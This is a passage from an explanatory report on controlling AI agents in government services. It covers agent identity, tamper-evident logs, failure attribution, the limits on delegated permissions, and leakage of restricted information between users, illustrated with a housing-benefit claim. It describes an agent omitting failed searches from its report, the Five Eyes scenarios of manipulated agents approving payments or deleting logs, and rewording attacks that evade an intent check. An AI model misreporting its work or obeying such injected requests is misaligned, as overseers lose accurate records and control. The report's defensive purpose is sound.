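Suppose that each certificate lasts for an hour. A records agent that finishes in four minutes needs only one, but an agent that works all afternoon has to renew, and each time SPIRE can repeat its checks and refuse if the agency has withdrawn the design. Unless other systems check a list of cancelled certificates, a withdrawn agent can keep working until its certificate expires, which takes an hour at most. With an annual API key, the delay could be a year. NIST observes that many organisations run short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be equally short-lived.

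When an agency removes an agent, it also has to remove everything the agent was given, including accounts, tokens and keys. NIST warns that another agent pursuing a goal can find leftover credentials and use them to gain wider access, even if its own permissions are strictly limited. The removed agent's entry should stay in the register, and the agency should never reuse its name, because an auditor may need to look the agent up years later.

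### NIST's work in 2026

NIST has so far concentrated on applying existing identity standards to agents. The February concept paper came from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how an organisation could identify agents, authorise them, link them to particular users, log their actions and track the data they use. Besides the standards already described, they listed Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, data and rules as a single graph.

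Most of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues asked:

- what information an agent's identity must include, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries;
- how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys;
- how agents can log their actions and intent so that others can verify the record and nobody can alter it unnoticed;
- how to connect an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that neither can be denied.

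The first project covers only agents inside an organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a serious omission for a benefits agency, since a tenant's personal agent may fill in the claim form. NIST acknowledged in its August post that services for the public are harder, because an organisation has little control over the identities of outside agents and may not be able to tell those agents from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

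The August post is firmer about agents within an organisation, and calls for each to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for their intended recipient. Agents on employees' computers should run in a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. NIST argues that the tools for much of this already exist but organisations neglect them for the sake of speed.

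Comments from industry suggest that the available infrastructure is less ready than that. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, replied to a separate NIST request about agent security. Its threat-modelling group described a gap between the detailed control that people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its own guidance the same month, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

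NIST had promised that the next post in its series would cover principles for "durable agentic design", and on 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). By then the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. The summary still describes the demonstration project as planned. An agency that wants to deploy a network now has standards and advice from NIST, but no worked example that NIST has built and tested.

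### Cossa's proposal for the intelligence agencies

An identity that one agency issues is of little use if another agency cannot check it. Douglas Cossa, the US Intelligence Community's chief information officer, raised this problem on 10 August 2026 at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa. His office oversees technology across the intelligence agencies, and he is the main information technology adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, according to his official ODNI biography, *Chief Information Officer*.

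In Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026), Cossa said that the government has no unified system for identifying agents across agencies. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request, regardless of where it comes from. Cossa argued that agents had upset this approach because agencies that used to give the least access possible were now giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". He thought agencies could reconcile agents with zero trust only if they "start with a common identity system". His office had invested in a shared identity service and planned to begin testing tools in working environments in the autumn.

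The article, paraphrasing Cossa, says that people, devices and agents need a digital birth certificate. The term is a fair description of a register entry, since a birth certificate records where someone came from and which authority vouches for that. But a birth certificate does not prove that its holder is the person it names, and it grants few permissions. Agents would also need the equivalent of a passport, which expires and can be checked against its holder, and of a death certificate.

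Agencies can share a common system without keeping one central register. SPIFFE lets separate organisations exchange the public keys they use to verify certificates, so each can recognise the other's agents while running its own register. This may suit intelligence agencies better, because anyone who stole a complete list of their AI agents, with purposes and owners, would learn a great deal. However, each agency then depends on how carefully the others register their agents.

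### What the log must hold

An identity makes an agent traceable only if something records what the agent did. For the claim with the cropped payslips, the log below shows roughly what someone would need to reconstruct the refusal. The principal in every entry is the same caseworker, officer 4471.

| Entry | Instance | Principal | Input | Grant | Action | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator 51 | 4471 | Claim file | Process this claim | Asked for identity, address and income | None |
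| 2 | Records 88 | 4471 | Request in 1 | Read records for this claim | Searched the registers | 1 |
| 3 | Records 88 | 4471 | Request in 1 | Read records for this claim | Read payslip scans 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Records 88 | 4471 | Results of 2 and 3 | Read records for this claim | Reported "earnings of £620" | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Orchestrator 51 | 4471 | Message in 4 | Process this claim | Forwarded the message | 4 |
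| 6 | Assessment 23 | 4471 | Message in 5, income rules | Assess this claim | Returned "Not eligible" | 5 |

An investigator starts with the refusal in entry 6 and follows the parent column backwards. The assessment agent saw only the message in entry 5. That message came from entry 4, which was based on the scans in entry 3. The investigator opens the scans and finds that the pay period is missing. Without the parent column, the entries would show only the order of events, which is not much help when several agents are working on hundreds of claims at once.

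The input column has to identify the exact text or file the agent received, including the version of the rules, because someone may since have rescanned the payslips or amended the income limit. The grant column shows the permission under which the agent acted, so an auditor can spot any action the permission didn't cover. The register holds the other details, such as the design and owner of Records 88.

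The harness or the database should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The records agent left the failed searches out of its account of its work, and it could also leave them out of a log it wrote itself. A second organisation's records can help expose such omissions. If the tax authority logs a query that is missing from the benefits agency's log, one of the two logs is incomplete.

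### Detecting a changed entry

Someone with access to the log, such as an administrator, may want to alter it, for example by removing entry 3. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable. It turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and changing even one character produces a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same value.

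The logging system calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text *e* and the hash before it:

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

If the administrator rewrites entry 3, its text no longer matches *h*₃. Recalculating *h*₃ would make *h*₄ wrong, because *h*₃ was part of its input, and the same applies to every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole system can recalculate them all, so the agency has to regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as an external auditor. The forged log would then end in a hash that differs from the auditor's copy. Entries made since the last copy could still be changed undetected, which is a reason to send copies often.

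To check one entry in this chain, an auditor may have to recalculate many others. Larger logs often use a Merkle tree, in which the system hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. An auditor who holds that value can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries with about 20 further hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The agency can provide this proof without disclosing any other claimant's data.

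The log can hold a hash of a payslip instead of the payslip itself. This keeps private material out of the log and lets the agency delete the document when the law requires. But hashing a short value, such as a wage of £620, gives little protection on its own, because anyone could hash every plausible wage until one matched the stored hash. The system should therefore add a secret random value before hashing.

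Hashes protect entries only from later changes. If the harness never recorded an action, or recorded a false statement, the chain will preserve the omission or falsehood. The same limit applies to the intentions that Booth and colleagues want agents to log. A verified entry can show that the assessment agent's model wrote "weekly pay assumed because most payslips are weekly", but not that this was why the model produced the answer.

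### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A person can read six log entries, but a network that handles thousands of claims will produce more than any team of investigators can read. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find where in the logs a failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set up the standard test. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The paper defines this as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have made the task succeed.

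Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of questioning the model: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and asking it repeatedly which half of the log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than chance, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not accurate enough for practical use either.

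*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having the model infer a hidden cause, propose the smallest correction, and predict how the task would then have gone. The share of correctly identified steps rose from 16.67% to 47.46% on the part of Who&When that comes from automatically generated systems, and from 12.07% to 29.31% on the more complex logs from hand-built systems. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead trained a small model for the purpose, using reliable examples made by replaying failed runs with corrections and by planting errors in successful ones. That model beat much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Who&When.

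These results come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. But at 29% accuracy, a tool would point to the wrong step in about seven cases out of ten, so an agency could use it to decide where an investigator looks first but not to assign blame. The logs in Who&When also come from tasks already known to have failed, whereas a wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal until someone appeals.

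### Harm with no single cause

Even perfect accuracy on this test would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the test assumes that every failure has one decisive step. In the payslip case, either agent could have prevented the refusal, the records agent by reporting the missing pay period or the assessment agent by asking for it. The definition selects the records agent because it acted earlier. Barrak's rule of blaming the planner for shared errors was a similar choice. Such a rule makes scoring possible, but a different rule would put the blame on a different agent, given the same log.

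The most useful correction may be to a step taken before the log's first entry. Whoever designed the handoff could have made the pay period a required field, and whoever scanned the payslips could have noticed the cropped edge.

Sometimes no single correction would have changed the outcome. Suppose the records agent also lists an adult son who has moved out, and his wages alone would put the household over the limit. The claim would still fail if only the pay period or only the household record were corrected. A test that changes one step at a time would show that neither error made a difference, although together they fully explain the refusal.

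A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one successful rerun with a corrected message proves little. An investigator would have to run both the original and corrected messages many times. If the claim fails in 18 of 20 runs with the original message and in 1 of 20 with the pay period added, the omission clearly mattered, though it did not make the refusal certain. The agency can run this test only if it still has the old model version, instructions and data, and a vendor may have withdrawn the model.

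Other harms involve no error by any agent. For example, the assessment agent might correctly send every claim with irregular earnings to an officer for review, and a scheduling agent might put the quickest reviews first to shorten the average wait. Tenants with three employers and changing hours could then wait for months because simpler cases keep going ahead of them. Each agent would have followed its instructions, and each log entry would be correct. An auditor could discover the problem only by comparing waiting times across many claimants, and fixing it would require changing a rule because no individual step was faulty.

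## Limiting the authority that one agent can pass to another

The log of the refused claim records the grant under which each agent acted. The records agent, for example, got its grant from the orchestrator. The agency therefore needs a rule for what authority one agent can give another, and software that enforces the rule regardless of what the agents' models output.

### The narrowing rule

An agent should be able to pass on only permissions that it holds itself. If the caseworker's scope for a claim is *S*₀, the orchestrator's is *S*₁, and so on down the delegation chain, then at every step

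*S*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₖ

where ⊆ means "lies within". It follows that the last agent in the chain can do nothing under its grant that the caseworker could not do herself.

Suppose the caseworker has six permissions for this one claim. She may read the claim file, search the identity and address registers, read the tenant's income record, record an assessment, set up a payment, and waive an old overpayment. In short form, her scope is {file, registers, income, assess, pay, waive}. She gives the orchestrator every permission except "waive", and this grant expires at 11:00. Three later requests turn out as follows.

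| Time | Request | Scope of the agent making the grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Orchestrator gives the records agent {file, registers, income} until 10:40 | {file, registers, income, assess, pay} until 11:00 | Valid |
| 10:20 | Records agent gives a helper {registers, pay} until 10:30 | {file, registers, income} until 10:40 | Refused, because the records agent lacks "pay" |
| 10:52 | Records agent gives a helper {income} until 10:55 | {file, registers, income} until 10:40 | Refused, because the records agent's own grant ran out at 10:40 |

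The second request may have an innocent purpose, such as confirming the landlord's bank account by sending a penny. The orchestrator and the caseworker both have "pay", but a grant is checked against the permissions of the agent making it, and the records agent doesn't have "pay". It has to ask the orchestrator to involve the payments agent. The third request is for a permission the records agent can pass on, but for too long. A helper's access must end no later than that of the agent granting it. Otherwise, the records agent could give a helper an hour's access at 10:39 and keep acting through it after its own access had expired.

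The comparison is only as reliable as the definitions of which permissions fall within others. For example, the software needs a rule that "read payslips" lies within "read the claim file". *Overlaying Governance*, a framework from Huawei (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), leaves this ordering to whoever writes the policy, because it differs from one field to another.

Narrowing is also weaker than least privilege, because the orchestrator could give all five of its permissions to every sub-agent without breaking the rule. It can pass on only permissions it holds, so it needs every permission that any sub-agent will use, which makes it the most attractive agent to attack. The agency can reduce this risk by having the caseworker give the "pay" permission directly to the payments agent once she has approved the amount.

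The rule is not enough for permissions that get used up. If the orchestrator may pay up to £700, it can give that same permission to two payments agents. Each grant is within the orchestrator's own limit, but together the two agents can pay £1,400. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for computing budgets. It requires that what an agent keeps, plus everything it allocates to agents below it, not exceed what it has left. The software also has to reserve each amount in one indivisible step, so that two agents starting at the same moment cannot both claim the same part of the budget.

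### The confused deputy

An agency can enforce narrowing perfectly and still lose money through an agent that has permissions of its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

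Every permission check had worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

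An agent that receives an account number or a file name as plain text has the same weakness as the compiler. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other Five Eyes cyber agencies, describes an organisation that lets an agent manage procurement. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took every action.

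In another of the guidance's scenarios, which involves no break-in, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not allowed to delete logs, but the agent can write to the whole file system, and it deletes them.

Narrower grants would not necessarily have prevented either incident. Suppose the payments agent in the housing case also makes corrections overnight, so it has standing permission to pay any claimant. The orchestrator grants it only {file}, to check the tenant's bank details. The file contains a note that the landlord is owed £900 and should have it today, and the payments agent sends the money. Every grant in the chain is valid, because {file} is within the orchestrator's scope, which is within the caseworker's. But the agent makes the payment using its standing permission, which was not passed along the chain,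 so the rule does not cover it.

### Checking the original principal's authority at each action

Before releasing money, the payment system could also check whether the officer at the start of the chain may make the payment and whether every grant between the officer and the agent covers it. The £900 payment would fail the second check because the payments agent received only {file} for this claim. The deletion of the firewall logs would fail the first because the insider who requested it had no right to delete them.

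Both tests are necessary. A caseworker may have authority to pay hundreds of tenants, so checking only her authority would let an agent working on one tenant's claim pay any of the others. The grants prevent this by tying her authority to a particular task.

Permission decisions can also become outdated. In a third scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer-support agent keeps relying on decisions made when it started, and an attacker uses one of them to reach sensitive account functions. The guidance recommends that a central service decide whether to allow each request when it arrives.

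Tripathi and colleagues build a similar protection into delegation itself. When one agent calls another, the call can use only tools that both agents may use. A payments agent could not make a payment for a caller that has no right to pay. But this rule would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing its statistics, which its users had no permission to do. Government agents can also legitimately need authority that their callers lack. For example, a fraud-screening agent might have to check a list that caseworkers must not see, and return only a yes or no. The safest arrangement is probably Hardy's, which limits that authority to one fixed operation and lets nothing a caller writes redirect it to another.

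### Tokens that carry a grant

Systems in different organisations need a way to present a grant to one another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines an extension to the OAuth standard for this. When the records agent needs to query the tax authority, its harness sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing the caseworker and one representing the agent, and specifies the service and scope it wants. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy, and issues a new token for that service. In the document's example, the new token lasts one minute.

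The server can issue an impersonation token or a delegation token. An impersonation token identifies only the caseworker, so the tax authority cannot tell that an agent is involved. A delegation token identifies the caseworker as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent is named in a field called "act", which can also contain the earlier actors, nested one inside another. A public body that must later show who did what should require delegation tokens.

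The standard allows a server to issue a token with less authority than the one it received, but leaves that decision to local policy. A request can also cover more than the developer intends. If the records agent requests "read" and "write" for both the tax database and the case system, the request covers every combination, including writing to the tax database. An agent that needs to read from one system and write to the other should get a separate token for each.

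The nested list of actors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard does not define how to check that each handoff took place. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and verifying the list across successive exchanges. An April version of this draft, published by the main internet standards body (IETF, 2026), names MCP and A2A among the systems with this gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisational boundaries. All are drafts, so two agencies that want to verify each other's chains still have to agree on their own method.

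Another kind of token lets its holder add restrictions without contacting a server, but never remove them. The issuing server has a secret key *K* and calculates a signature for the grant *g*:

*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *g*)

Here *H* is a keyed version of the hash function that protects the log. Before passing the token on, the orchestrator's harness adds a restriction *r*₁, such as "read only", and calculates a new signature from the old one:

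*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁)

It hands over *g*, *r*₁ and *s*₁, and keeps *s*₀ secret. The records agent can add a further restriction in the same way. To remove "read only" it would need *s*₀, which nobody can feasibly compute from *s*₁. A system that knows *K* can repeat the calculation, confirm the final signature and check that the requested action meets every restriction.

Any organisation that can verify such a token can also create one, since both need *K*. Designs with public keys avoid this problem. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) mentions one, the Agent Identity Protocol, which passes narrowing tokens through several agents and in which verification takes about 0.05 milliseconds. In all such designs, the server does not learn of grants made without it, so the agency has to log them some other way and will find them harder to cancel.

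### Chain length, expiry and revocation

A grant can also limit further delegation. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, a limit of zero forbids the recipient to delegate, and a limit of one allows a single further step. If the orchestrator had a limit of one, it could use the three sub-agents, but the records agent could not start a helper, whatever permissions the helper asked for. Short chains are easier to audit and contain fewer handoffs where a summary can go wrong. But the limit does not restrict how many sub-agents an agent can start, so an orchestrator with a limit of one could still start a thousand.

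The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to forbid unapproved delegation that lacks an explicit expiry time and a record of the chain of grants, and to withdraw a subtask's extra permissions as soon as the subtask ends. An expiry time alone may end access too late. If the caseworker realises at 10:25 that the tenant is her cousin, she has to withdraw from the case, and every agent working under her authority should lose access at once. But the records agent's grant runs until 10:40.

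OAuth token exchange does not solve this by itself. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange is a single event that leaves no firm link between the old token and the new one, and that cancelling the first does not generally cancel the second. The agency would have to build that link. Otherwise, the records agent could keep reading for another 15 minutes, or for at most one minute if its tokens expired as quickly as the one in the standard's example.

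Ibrahim and Li avoid the problem by keeping authority out of tokens. Their system stores who has delegated to whom in a graph and works out permissions from it each time an agent asks to act. When someone deletes the link from the caseworker to the orchestrator, the orchestrator and every agent below it fail their next check, unless another active chain of delegation supports them. Every system that enforces the checks needs access to the graph, which may be hard to arrange between departments.

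Revoking delegated authority, however quickly, affects only later actions. It cannot recall a payment or remove an income figure from an agent's working context, and stopping the agents themselves requires separate controls.

### SentinelAgent

SentinelAgent, published by Patil in April 2026, is the most detailed attempt to combine these limits for US federal agencies. Its agents cannot grant each other permissions directly. To delegate, an agent sends a request to a separate program, the Delegation Authority Service, naming the recipient, the permissions and the subtask. The service signs a token or refuses, and other systems accept only tokens it has signed. The service is not a language model and does not follow instructions in the text it reads, so an attacker cannot use such instructions to make it sign. However, one of its checks uses a small neural network to compare two sentences.

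The system is meant to guarantee seven properties:

1. Each agent's authority lies within that of the agent before it.
2. Each subtask remains consistent with the intent of the original request.
3. The policies that applied at the start continue to apply, and a handoff to another organisation can only add to them.
4. An auditor can trace any action back to the person who started the chain.
5. After the service detects a violation, the number of further unauthorised actions stays within a limit that depends on the risk.
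6. An agent can make only the software calls on a list for its scope.
7. An agent can return only the types of output on a similar list.

Patil illustrates them with a disability claim. The service gives an intake agent permission to read records and check eligibility, and the intake agent passes only the permission to read records to a records agent. When the records agent tries to send data to an outside address, a filter blocks the call because it is not on the list. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces an output labelled "demographic profile". The service blocks that output too, because the list allows only record data, summaries and counts.

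The fifth property works through revocation, in which the service cancels the offending token and every token below it. Agents need fresh approval for each high-risk action, such as changing personal data, deleting a record or sending something outside, so cancellation stops these immediately. Agents reading personal data check in only at intervals. If the interval were 30 seconds and an agent read four records a second, it could read up to 120 more after losing its authority. An agency with medical or classified files would probably want to treat reading as high-risk too, because disclosure can't be undone once the agent's operator or an attacker has seen its output.

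All the properties except intent are exact rules. Patil tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, and found no violations in 2.7 million states. This is good evidence for the design, but a bug in the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code could still break any of the rules, and an attacker who took over the service could break all of them.

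Patil then tested the system on 516 invented scenarios from 13 areas of federal work, including 150 attacks and 366 legitimate scenarios. The system stopped every attack and blocked nothing legitimate. The list of permitted calls stopped 130 attacks and the list of permitted outputs stopped the other 20, so the intent check was not needed for the perfect score. However, the intent check can stop some attacks earlier, before the agent receives a token.

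When Patil tested the intent check alone on 23 carefully worded attacks, it caught three, or 13%. Training the neural network on 190 examples from government had raised its detection of malicious subtasks from 1.7% to 88.3% in cross-validation, where each example was used to test a network trained on others. The paper does not make clear whether Patil used the trained or the untrained network on the 23 attacks. If it was the trained one, rewording undid most of the gain from training. If not, the 13% is weak evidence of how well a trained check would hold up.

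The perfect score on the benchmark is weak evidence of how the system would perform against real attackers. Patil built both the system and the benchmark, and acknowledges designing each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. A real attacker would look for something outside those categories. Patil concedes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of output and had an innocent description. In the disability example, a demographic profile labelled "summary" might well pass.

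### Two other frameworks

Ibrahim and Li published their framework in June 2026, and Tripathi and colleagues at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania published theirs in August. Both frameworks start from existing permissions and add rules for agents, but they protect against different mistakes.

Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent in their framework can access a resource only if a person holds the permission, an unbroken chain of live delegations connects that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a scope that includes the resource. An agent therefore has no standing permissions of its own to misuse, which removes one cause of the confused deputy problem.

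The proof guarantees that some authorised person has delegated authority to the agent, but that may not be the person who made the current request. Suppose two caseworkers share a records agent, and only one of them may open the files of tenants in witness protection. If the other asks for such a file, the agent can still satisfy all three conditions through the authorised caseworker's delegation. The agency could prevent this by giving each caseworker a separate instance of the agent with its own identity and delegations.

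The three conditions also do not require each agent's scope to lie within that of the agent before it. For example, the caseworker may be allowed to read income and medical records, while the orchestrator's session covers only income records. A sub-agent could still read the medical records if someone opened a session for it that covered them. An organisation that wants each agent's scope to stay within the previous agent's has to add that requirement.

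Ibrahim and Li measured speed but did not test attacks. With about 786,000 relations in the graph, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The mean check time was up to 2.2 times as long as without the agent rules, because a few checks were much slower.

Under the policy algebra, when one agent calls another, the call gets only the tools and memory that both may use, the smaller of their two budgets, and the stricter of their two security profiles. If either agent needs human approval for an action, so does the call. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy never grants more authority than either agent's own policy, and that every restriction it imposes comes from at least one of them. An agent therefore cannot escape a restriction by giving the work to a less restricted agent. In their tests, all 104 attempts to do so failed.

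Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with a common setup that checks the user's role and a list of allowed tools. They used a workload of 1,936 actions, 842 of them unsafe.

| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions wrongly stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |

The first row includes actions that had to wait for a person's approval, so it does not measure how many the system finally prevented. The 44 unsafe actions that went straight through did so mainly because of faulty descriptions, such as a document with the wrong classification or a tool whose entry did not mention a risk. The algebra combines labels correctly but cannot detect false ones, so the proofs do not cover these errors. As with SentinelAgent, the people who built the system also built the test.

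### Permissions are exact and purposes are not

Software can always check whether one set of permissions, such as {registers, pay}, lies within another, such as {file, registers, income}, but it has no comparable way to decide whether a subtask serves the purpose for which the caseworker started the chain. Patil gives eight examples of task descriptions that have both an honest and a harmful reading. "Generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns" could be part of a quality review or a way to find grounds for refusing more people. An instruction to check applicants against outside databases could be fraud detection or unauthorised surveillance.

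Patil compares the difficulty to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Patil says this is only an analogy, and the examples show the difficulty without it. If the same sentence can describe an honest task or a harmful one, a check based only on that sentence must produce the same result for both. A person who saw only the sentence would do no better. A better model could use more context, such as the original request and the agent's earlier actions, and might catch many of the reworded attacks, but an attacker could still try to influence its judgment.

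The agency can enforce part of a purpose through permissions by limiting a grant to one claim, naming the office that will receive the result, and forbidding the agent to keep a copy. For example, a summary of refusals is less useful to someone who wants more refusals if only the quality team can open it. Permissions cannot separate some uses, because an agent that reads the tenant's income to assess the claim makes the same call to the same record as one that reads it to look for an unrelated debt. At best, the agency can tell them apart later by what each agent did with the information.

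### When nobody knows what an agent will need

Narrow scopes are easiest to write for work that hardly needs an agent. The records agent is useful because it can find another source when a payslip does not show the pay period, but this also means nobody can list in advance every source it will need. If its scope leaves out the employer's filings with the tax authority, the agent will be unable to use them even when it identifies them as the right source. Adding every source that might help would give it access to a great deal that most claims do not require. Cossa described this pressure towards wide access.

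Tripathi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the trade-off in stricter control. Their stricter system intervened in 233 more unsafe actions than the simpler one and in 23 more safe ones, but more than two in five actions in their workload were unsafe. If the same rates held in an agency where one action in a thousand was unsafe, then in every 100,000 actions the stricter system would catch about 28 more unsafe ones and wrongly interrupt about 2,100 more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 28 would have done. It could easily be worthwhile for payments, but much less easily for searches of a public register.

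Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting the resources an agent can reach, since listing all its possible actions is impractical. In the housing case, the records agent could read any source that the law allows the agency to consult for this claim, without a list of approved queries. This works for reading within a single claim, where the agent needs freedom to search and the claim sets a boundary. It is a poor way to control payments, because the agency knows exactly what the agent should do and can specify the amount, the recipient and the number of payments.

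An agent can request more access when it has a need the agency did not foresee. For example, the records agent reports that it needs the employer's filing, and the orchestrator grants access if its own scope includes the filing. This is fast, but because the orchestrator's model decides what to release, a persuasive sub-agent could obtain anything within the orchestrator's scope. The agency could let the orchestrator extend read access within the claim, but have it send the caseworker every request to change a record or move money. Requests that recur across many claims would show which permissions the standard grant should have included.

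The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners take a more cautious approach than any of these schemes. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. By that standard, a benefits agency should not yet run the housing network, however carefully it limits the agents' authority, because the network reads tax records and pays out public money.

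## Keeping restricted information from spreading between agents

Permissions control which records an agent may open, but not what it writes afterwards. A records agent allowed to read the tenant's tax record can put the income figure into a message, and every agent that receives the message has the figure without opening the record. Governments have long had the same problem with their staff, and in the 1970s computer scientists expressed some of the usual remedies mathematically. Those remedies are hard to apply to a language model, because anything in its context may influence anything it writes.

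### Classification, compartments and need-to-know

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sorts classified information into three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). The agency that creates a document marks which portions are classified and at what level. Anyone who summarises the document has to carry the markings into the summary.

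According to The IT Law Wiki, an officer must generally have the right clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information before reading it. A US security briefing hosted by The Black Vault makes the holder of the information responsible for confirming a requester's identity, clearance and need-to-know. Agencies do part of this check in advance by using compartments, each of which covers a particular source or programme. Only people the agency has admitted to a compartment may read its material, whatever their clearance.

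An agent that passes on classified information takes over the holder's job of deciding who should receive it. Software can check the recipient's identity, clearance level and compartments against a register, but deciding whether the recipient needs a particular fact for the current task often takes judgement. Civilian agencies also have to decide who needs which facts, but without clearance levels. A housing officer may need to know that a tenant has priority, but not that the reason is a medical condition.

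### When one agent serves several people

Suppose two intelligence analysts share a research agent. One gives the agent an informant's report about a port. The next day, the other analyst, who has no access to that informant's reports, asks for background on the same port. If the report is still in the agent's context or memory, the model may well use it, because it is relevant and improves the answer. Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. It can happen without an attacker, and the second analyst may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

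*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training models mainly on conversations with a single user. The chat formats in the study had only one user role, so the software had to merge several people's messages into one text, with only the attached names to separate them.

The best-known measurement comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 20 generated meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague must not find out. The colleague then joins the meeting, and a model has to summarise it for everyone who attended. The prompt included an instruction to protect privacy, but GPT-4's summaries revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT's 57%. Over ten runs, GPT-4 leaked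 at least once in 80% of the scenarios. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. The sample is small and the models are old, so the often-repeated figure of roughly 40% is weak evidence about current systems.

More recently, Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, several of them from 2026, as gatekeepers of a confidential resource such as a salary database. Simulated users with and without authorisation questioned the model in the same conversation, and in some runs the unauthorised users applied pressure or falsely claimed permission. One score measured how well the model withheld data from users without access, and the other measured how well it served users with access.

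| Model | Privacy (out of 100) | Service to authorised users (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked restricted information, but it also failed to answer many people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid leaks and still answer legitimate requests.

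Protection tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so an agency that tested it with single questions would have seen only the higher score. *Loose Lips* (2026), which tested mostly small models, instead found that the leakage rate per turn peaked in the first turn or two and then fell. Six-turn conversations still released up to three times as much distinct private information as one-turn conversations, so both studies support keeping exchanges short.

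The effect of having several people present is less clear. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, found more leakage in groups than in matching one-to-one conversations. When Yang and colleagues reran some of their tests without the other users, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points over the conversation instead of 20.2. GPT-5.2, by contrast, leaked nothing with other users present but disclosed protected details in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. Limiting an agent to one person at a time therefore gives little protection if the secret is still in its context.

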